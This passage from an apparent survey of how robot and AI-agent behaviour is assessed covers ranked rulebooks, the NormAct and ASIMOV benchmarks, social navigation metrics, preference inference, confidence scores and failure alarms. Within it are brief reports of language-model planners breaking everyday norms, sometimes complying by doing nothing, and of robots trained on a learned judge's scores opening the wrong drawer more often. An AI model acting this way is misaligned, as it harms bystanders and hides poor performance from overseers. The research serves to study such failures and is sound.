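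The last row is an incomplete ranking, which Censi and colleagues deliberately allow. It requires the robot to stay out of the cycle lane but leaves the choice between the other two actions to the manufacturer, who can add further rankings later. An assessor using this rulebook would fail a robot that entered the cycle lane and pass one that took either of the other actions.

Strict ranking can also give absurd results. If lateness ranks above interruption, the robot should interrupt any number of conversations to reduce its lateness by one second. One remedy is to define the violation more carefully, for example by counting lateness only when the delay could harm the patient. Another is to give two rules the same rank and combine them with weights. With the weights above, the robot would wait three minutes but not five, and would never enter the cycle lane to save time.

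The order can also depend on the situation. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. The assessor should define these exceptions before the trials, because otherwise almost any impolite run could be excused as urgent.

### Who should rank the rules

Censi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the ranking of rules changes how hard a car crashes. They gave the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When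 avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane, and the impact was faster.

A manufacturer worried about lawsuits may prefer the second ranking even if the people in the vehicles do not. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate. Engineers could then decide the details lower in the ranking. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200.

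Even after a public debate, an assessor still has to check whether the formula represents the outcome. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people affected. Until such a method exists, an assessor can at least report each kind of violation separately, so that readers with other priorities can judge the policy for themselves.

### Norms that nobody mentions

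Even a well-chosen set of rules only helps if the robot notices when a rule applies. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The norms fall into five groups: public rules, etiquette, responsibility for shared resources, privacy and ownership, and social relationships. In every scene, the evidence for the norm is visible, and a planner can reach the goal either by following the norm or by breaking it. In one task, a lost robot has to ask for directions when some people nearby are in conversation and another person is free.

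Three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, planned the actions. Each attempted every scene with no hint about norms, with a general hint such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule, such as an instruction to use the crossing. The table gives percentages of all attempts.

| Hint | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached | Failed to recognise the norm | Gave up the goal or the norm for the other |
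|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| General | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts, and about 70% of those successful attempts broke the norm. The planners could often behave well when reminded. In one task, they had to find a friend's ball without entering someone else's bedroom uninvited. They followed that norm in 0.7% of attempts without a hint and in 71.3% when given the rule. An assessor who writes the norms into the test instructions will therefore overestimate how well a robot behaves when nobody reminds it.

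Compliance alone can be misleading too. When the planners received the rule against interrupting conversations, compliance in that task rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of attempts that also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Since speaking to anyone in the scene counted as reaching the goal, in half of all attempts the planners apparently obeyed the rule by speaking to nobody.

Zhao and colleagues then tested which information helps, but only on Gemini 3 Pro. Its compliance was 21.6% without a hint and 24.5% with five general norms retrieved from a large database. A human-written description of the relevant facts, such as the position of a crossing, raised compliance to 67.1% without stating any norm. This suggests that the model could already apply the norms but failed to identify the facts in the scene that made them relevant.

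NormPredictor, a small vision-language model trained to write a hint from an image of the scene, identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. Its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2% and increased the share of attempts that met both the goal and the norm from 19.5% to 46.0%. When NormPredictor wrote its hints without the image, that share was only 15.8%, so the improvement depended on the image.

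The scenes are short and synthetic, without sensor noise or the difficulties of controlling a real body. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms are neither complete nor universal across cultures. For four tasks, another language model scored part of the output. It agreed with the only human checker on 238 of 240 sampled outputs. Zhao and colleagues tested NormPredictor with only one planner, and they warn that a wrong hint could mislead a robot.

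### Recognising danger and avoiding it

Recognising that an instruction is dangerous is a separate ability from completing tasks. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, test it with the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model must decide whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some situations come from hospital injury reports. Others are ordinary photographs from homes and offices with a hazard added by an image generator, such as a child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. The right answer can depend on the context. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes.

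The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. Sermanet and colleagues also generated "constitutions", lists of written rules that the model receives with each question. At best, the model's answers with a generated constitution agreed with the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. The researchers do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and cultures differ.

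A model that scores high on such questions can recognise a bad instruction when asked about it, but a robot may still make the same mistake while carrying out a task. The NormAct results suggest that the gap between recognising such mistakes and avoiding them can be large.

A high rate of task completion does not show that a policy behaves appropriately. Without a hint, Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.6% of its goals, while the other two NormAct planners averaged about 62%. Yet it followed the norm in 21.6% of attempts, compared with an average of about 26% for the other two. After training on a learned judge's scores, the drawer-opening robots also completed more tasks but opened the wrong drawer more often. These comparisons are too few to show that capable policies generally behave worse, but they do show that a policy that completes more tasks is not necessarily safer or more considerate.

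### Measuring how a robot moves among people

Francis and colleagues list eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell what the robot intends), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative when two parties block each other, and adapting to the context. An assessor can survey people about these qualities or compute proxies for them from the robot's path.

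The most common proxies use distance. In research on personal space, "intimate" distance often extends to 0.45 metres and "personal" distance to 1.2 metres. Assessors can record the robot's smallest distance from anyone during a trip, or the share of the trip it spent within 0.5 metres of someone. Other measures include time to collision, which NAVSIM also checks, and how jerkily the robot moved.

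These numbers are easy to compute and repeatable, but they can rank behaviour the wrong way. Suppose two people stand talking 1.8 metres apart, and a robot half a metre wide drives exactly between them. It stays 0.65 metres from each, so it does not violate the half-metre limit. Another robot says "excuse me" and passes someone at 0.4 metres because the corridor is narrow. This counts as a violation, though most people would probably mind it less. Francis and colleagues note that such signals do not improve a robot's score on standard measures.

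Researchers do not yet know how closely distance predicts bystanders' ratings. Francis and colleagues propose collecting a large dataset with both computed measures and survey answers to calculate the correlations between them. They also found no convincing way to show that one measure is better than another. The link between distance and ratings may well be strong for a single type of encounter, such as passing a stranger in a wide corridor, and weak across types. An assessor should therefore check the link in the setting where the robot will work.

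Surveys measure appropriateness more directly, but they are expensive and have their own biases. People behave differently when they first meet a robot than after a hundred encounters, and robot researchers rate robots differently from the public. Some participants in the symposium behind the guidelines described robots that rarely hit anyone on the development team but collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

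Francis and colleagues recommend filtering out bad policies in simulation with computed measures. Once a robot is reliable enough to be near people, researchers should survey those people with tested questions and report the whole distribution of results, because an average can hide rare bad encounters.

### When raters disagree

An average can also hide a conflict between groups. Suppose 100 people who use the same pavement rate two versions of the medicine robot from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent). Sixty are commuters in a hurry and forty are unsteady on their feet.

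| Version | 60 commuters | 40 unsteady walkers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Slow | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

The averages are identical, but 40% of the people find the fast robot unacceptable, while nobody finds the slow one unacceptable. The average also depends on who takes part. If researchers recruit mostly students, so that 80% of the raters resemble the commuters, the fast robot scores 4.2 and the slow one 3.2.

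Ratings are still worth combining. The pharmacy has to choose some speed for the robot, and if it waited for everyone to agree, it would never choose one. Mistakes and passing moods in individual ratings cancel out in an average. A fixed rule for combining ratings also prevents a developer from choosing the raters who like the product.

Averaging is questionable because it treats a commuter's saved minute and another person's fear of falling as amounts on the same scale, which the numbers 1 and 5 don't establish. A majority vote discards even more information, because it gives the same label to a 60–40 split and to unanimous agreement.

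Such a label can also change depending on who votes. If 60% of the public finds an action acceptable and five randomly chosen people vote on it, the majority will call it acceptable only 68% of the time. Even a model that always gave the public's majority view would disagree with the label on about a third of such questions. Sermanet and colleagues used voting to settle their human labels, so some of the 15.7% disagreement that remained under the best constitution may reflect divided opinion rather than mistakes by the model.

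Averaging therefore suits random error better than conflicts of interest. Asking the same people again after a week helps to distinguish the two. If the unsteady walkers give the fast robot a 1 again, their first rating was not a random error. The pharmacy could then require an average of at least 2.5 in each group, which the fast robot fails. This protects the minority but gives every recognised group a veto, so someone has to justify the choice of groups before seeing the ratings.

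Sometimes the robot can avoid the conflict by driving fast on an empty pavement and slowing down near people. Knox and colleagues suggest including information about whose interests are at stake in a policy's input, so that one reward function could serve different places. This helps only when the robot can recognise who is present and the groups don't need different things at the same moment.

### Goals and planning errors

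Developers could learn norms from what people do instead of asking them. Censi and colleagues suggest using local driving data to learn how much clearance a car should keep, while ranking fixed safety rules above the learned clearance. Suppose drivers in a town pass cyclists at 0.9 metres on average. They may consider that distance right, or they may want to leave 1.5 metres but misjudge the width of their cars. Developers who build a system to copy the 0.9 metres are assuming that the drivers intend to leave that distance.

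Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The drivers' behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible goal, including these:

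- They want nothing at all and pass at 0.9 metres by reflex.
- They want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly.
- They want the opposite of what they do, and always choose the worst action.

All of these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more recordings would not help to choose between them.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that contains any explanation (p, R) can apply p to R to obtain π. A few more instructions then turn π into the explanation by reflex. If p_π is the planner that always produces π, then

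K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for a small constant c. The reflex explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one possible. Reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any realistic account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation.

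Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, and that people did not get these from observing behaviour alone. Anyone who dismisses the reversed explanation as ridiculous is making a normative assumption.

Another reply is to assume that people usually choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Methods based on this assumption work well on many well-defined problems, but they fail when errors are systematic. If every driver misjudges the car's width in the same direction, the method will treat the error as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in methods that start from this assumption and use data to correct it. They hope a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

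Developers can also ask drivers and cyclists whether 0.9 metres is enough. Answers are behaviour too, so interpreting them requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. That can be wrong, for instance when a patient praises the robot out of politeness, but it is a much weaker assumption than that drivers intend everything they do. If drivers and cyclists both say that 0.9 metres is too close, the developers have a reason to treat the recorded distance as a common error and set a larger one.

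## Can the agent tell whether it is fit for a given task?

Engineers can assess a robot from outside with trials, judges and surveys. If the robot plans with a model, they can also use the predictions it already makes about the consequences of its actions to estimate, before it sets off, how well it will do. A dispatcher could then cancel a delivery that seems likely to fail.

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework from Israelsen and colleagues, splits this estimate into five factors.

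| Factor | Question | Worked-out computation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | Will the returns meet the evaluator's standard? | Yes |
| Solver quality | Does the planner search well enough for this task? | Yes |
| Model validity | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | Only in simple cases |
| Alignment with intent | Do the task description and the reward match what the user wants? | No |
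| Past experience | How have this agent and others done on similar tasks? | No |

### From simulated returns to a confidence score

To compute the outcome score, the agent simulates its policy many times in its own model and records the return of each run. The evaluator supplies a standard z*, the lowest acceptable return. A program then calculates two averages over all the runs. U is the average amount by which returns exceed the standard, counting zero for runs that fall short. L is the average amount by which they fall short, counting zero for the rest. The score is

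(U − L)/(U + L)

which is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run misses it, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

Suppose the medicine robot has two policies. Policy A touches something on one trip in fifty, so it returns 86 on 98% of trips and −414 on the other 2%. Policy B never touches anything but is slow on half of its trips, so it returns 86 or 66 with equal probability. Both have a mean return of 76. With a standard of 70, the scores are

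A: U = 0.98 × 16 = 15.68, L = 0.02 × 484 = 9.68, score = 6/25.36 = 0.24

B: U = 0.5 × 16 = 8, L = 0.5 × 4 = 2, score = 6/10 = 0.60

The numerator is 6 in both cases because U − L always equals the mean return minus the standard. The denominator is the average distance from the standard, which is larger for A because of its rare but heavy losses. The safer policy therefore gets a higher score, which it would not get from the mean alone.

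This preference for safety reverses when the standard is above the mean. With a standard of 80, A scores −0.25 and B scores −0.40, so A looks better even though it is riskier. With a standard of 76, both score 0. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't always distinguish narrow from wide spreads of returns. They suggest calculating it for a range of standards, or using separate thresholds for gains and losses.

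They also describe a version that counts how often runs meet the standard and ignores by how much they exceed or miss it. With a standard of 70, A would score 0.96 and B would score 0. This version suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but here it would hide the difference between a late delivery and a collision.

For the doughnut truck, a standard of 0 means the truck must arrive within ten time steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, so the score was negative. The planner had computed the best possible policy for its model, so the low score was due to the difficulty of the task, not a poor search.

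### Comparing the planner with a trusted one

A poor search can also lower the outcome score. On a map with several escape routes, the best policy scored well, but a policy from an unfinished computation scored −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score might conclude that the roads were the problem. The solver score therefore compares the agent's planner with a trusted planner, usually one that uses more time or memory than the robot has available.

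Running the trusted planner before every delivery would be impractical, so engineers run it in advance on a set of training tasks and train a surrogate model to predict the mean and spread of the planner's returns on new tasks. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues used 341 randomly generated road networks.

The calculation treats both sets of returns as normally distributed. Let μ_a and σ_a be the mean and standard deviation for the agent's planner, and μ_t and σ_t those for the trusted one. The Hellinger distance H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears:

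H² = 1 − √(2σ_aσ_t/(σ_a² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_a − μ_t)²/(4(σ_a² + σ_t²)))

To account for the size of the difference, the program also divides the gap between the means by the range of returns in the training tasks, which gives a fraction f. Then

M = H√f if the agent's mean is higher, and −H√f if it is lower

score = 2/(1 + e^(−5M))

A score of 1 means that the planner matches the trusted one, while scores near 0 and 2 mean that it is much worse or much better. (The printed formulas in the paper reverse the sign of M and divide it by 5, which contradicts the paper's own results.)

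Suppose the trusted planner's return averages 80 and the agent's planner's averages 60, both with a standard deviation of 20. H is then 0.34. If returns in the training tasks ranged over 500 points, f is 0.04 and the score is 0.83. If they ranged over 50 points, f is 0.4 and the score drops to 0.51, because the 20-point gap is a larger part of the range.

Assuming that returns are normally distributed can hide rare disasters. Policy A's returns have a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 70, so a return of −414 is seven standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, a return that low would almost never occur, but it occurs on one trip in fifty. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be questionable for the truck too, because its returns form two separate groups depending on whether the gang catches it.

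The solver score was tested on two road networks. On the one with 13 intersections, the trusted planner searched nine steps ahead. Planners that searched six to ten steps ahead did about as well, while those that searched one to three steps did much worse. On the network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner searched 25 steps ahead, and only the planners that searched 22 and 28 steps matched it. A planner that is good enough for a small network may therefore fail on a larger one, and the solver score can show this before the truck leaves.

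Looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the longer-range planners detected enough danger to delay moving, and lost points for every step they waited.

The trusted planner does not always outperform the agent's planner. In a test with the surrogate model, the trusted planner searched eight steps ahead and the agent's planner searched three. The agent's planner did slightly better when the truck moved in the intended direction only 25% of the time, and slightly worse when it did so 75% of the time.

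### Why the other three factors are harder to compute

The outcome and solver scores take the model and reward as given and compare the numbers they produce. The other three factors concern whether people built the right model and reward, and it is less clear what a program should measure to find out.

Model validity is the closest to being computable. A program can calculate how probable the robot's recorded movements are under its model, and statisticians have standard tests for this when the model lists its transition probabilities explicitly. The problem is still open for many models that consist of a simulator or a neural network. The tests also require recorded movements, so they can't be used before the first delivery in a new town.

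Alignment has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the reward ranks outcomes as the user would. Engineers can investigate this with methods for comparing rewards and preferences. Coverage is whether the task description includes everything that matters, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can establish coverage. A medicine robot whose model omits temperature lacks coverage, and changing the weights in its reward can't fix that.

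To use past experience, someone has to decide which earlier tasks are similar enough and which lessons carry over. Suppose the motorcycle gang starts saving fuel by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. Another company's truck may already have encountered this, but the agent's model cannot represent it.

### High confidence in a bad policy

FaMSeC's main weakness is that both computed scores rely on the agent's own model and, when the outcome is a return, on its written reward. If either is wrong, a bad policy can receive excellent scores. A medicine-delivery robot whose model omits temperature simulates a delivery on a hot afternoon exactly as it would on a cool morning, so its outcome score doesn't change.

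The corridor robot can have a good solver score and still perform badly. With the flawed bonus for forward steps, the 100-step planner predicts a return of 62, but the true return is −10. If the standard is 50, the predicted return gives an outcome score of 1. The solver score is also 1 against any trusted planner that finds the best plan for the same reward and model.

Israelsen and colleagues reply that the framework has two safeguards. First, the factors can be used to check each other, since a low solver score is a reason to doubt the outcome score and poor model validity is a reason to doubt both. Second, an outside evaluator sets the standard, so the agent can't lower it. They accept that this protection is limited, because most of the data still come from the agent's own version of the task. The cross-checks are also incomplete while nobody can compute the alignment factor.

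They therefore recommend comparing predictions with actual results, for example with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the medicine robot predicts a 98% chance of success on every trip but succeeds on 90%, its Brier score is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.98² = 0.096

If the robot had predicted a 90% chance of success, its Brier score would have been 0.090, where lower is better. A robot that always fails and always predicts a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score of 0, so the Brier score measures the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the policy. Calculating it also requires the true outcomes.

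Even imperfect scores can help people make decisions. In an earlier study that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 people recruited online supervised a simulated doughnut truck, authorising or cancelling each delivery on randomly generated maps. The researchers paid them for successful deliveries and penalised them heavily if a gang caught the truck and lightly for cancelling. The group that received both outcome and solver reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the planner.

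Two later studies had similar results. One compared the reports with randomly generated ones, and the other used a physical robot. These studies suggest that people can use the reports well, but they didn't test what happens when the agent's reward omits something important.

### Alarms during a run

A robot that was likely to succeed when it set out can also run into trouble on the way. One remedy is to recalculate the outcome score whenever the robot's movements become too improbable under its model. But many robot policies have no explicit model to simulate. They are large neural networks, known as vision-language-action models, that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

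*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure alarm for such policies. A second, much smaller network takes the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer before it produces a movement, and converts them into a failure score at each moment. In one version, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the running total.

To train the small network, people label recorded runs as successes or failures, but don't have to mark when a failure began. Training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones. Because the alarm learns from observed outcomes, it needs neither a written reward nor a model of the world, but it can't learn about failures that the labels omit.

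The researchers tested the alarm on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, and kept three randomly chosen tasks out of training. On new runs of the training tasks, the alarm separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.87. On the three unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, but this was still better than the alternatives they tested. In simulation, the average AUROC for unfamiliar tasks was 0.78.

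Some of these failures were hard to predict because the robot was making progress toward the goal but ran out of time. The alarm caught others very early, identifying 40% of one simulated policy's failures after the first time step.

Liang and colleagues note that alarms based on internal features can detect a failure before it becomes visible, but engineers have to retrain them for each policy. An outside monitor can work with many policies. Sentinel, for example, uses a general-purpose vision-language model to predict whether the robot will finish in time.

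### Choosing the alarm threshold

Engineers can use conformal calibration to set the failure score at which the alarm goes off, based on successful runs that were not used in training. In a simple version, they record the highest failure score in each of n such runs and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a rate α, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

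With 19 successful runs and α = 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest value. If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, assuming no ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This is true whatever the shape of the score distribution. *SAFE* uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run.

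Wan and colleagues describe a similar use of conformal prediction for written safety rules. Engineers measure how far off earlier predictions were and use those errors to set a safety margin for new ones.

The guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of runs would satisfy it too, although it would miss 90% of failures.

Suppose the medicine robot fails on 2% of trips, and its alarm goes off on 60% of failures and 10% of successes. In 1,000 trips, the alarm goes off on 12 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 successes. Only 11% of the alarms are correct, and the alarm misses eight failures. If a person could rescue every delivery after a correct alarm, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%, but someone would have to respond to 110 alarms.

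### When the guarantee lapses

The argument for the threshold fails if the new run comes from different conditions than the calibration runs, because its score is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking. Suppose engineers calibrate the alarm on smooth pavements and then send the robot over cobbles. If shaking raises the failure score on every trip, the alarm may go off during most successful deliveries. If the new conditions lower the score instead, false alarms become rarer but the alarm may miss more failures.

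*SAFE* reports this problem with an alarm calibrated on familiar tasks and used on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the other methods tested kept to the limit on every benchmark either.

Even if conditions don't change, the guarantee holds only on average over the mix of runs used for calibration. If 90% of the pharmacy's trips are on smooth pavements and 10% are on cobbles, a false-alarm rate of 5% on pavements and 55% on cobbles averages 10%. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for cobbles, but they need enough successful runs on cobbles to do so.

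Someone also has to know that those runs were successful. If the pharmacy counts every arrival as a success, trips that spoiled the medicine go into the calibration data too. Any unusual scores on those trips would then raise the threshold, making the alarm less likely to go off the next time the medicine spoils.
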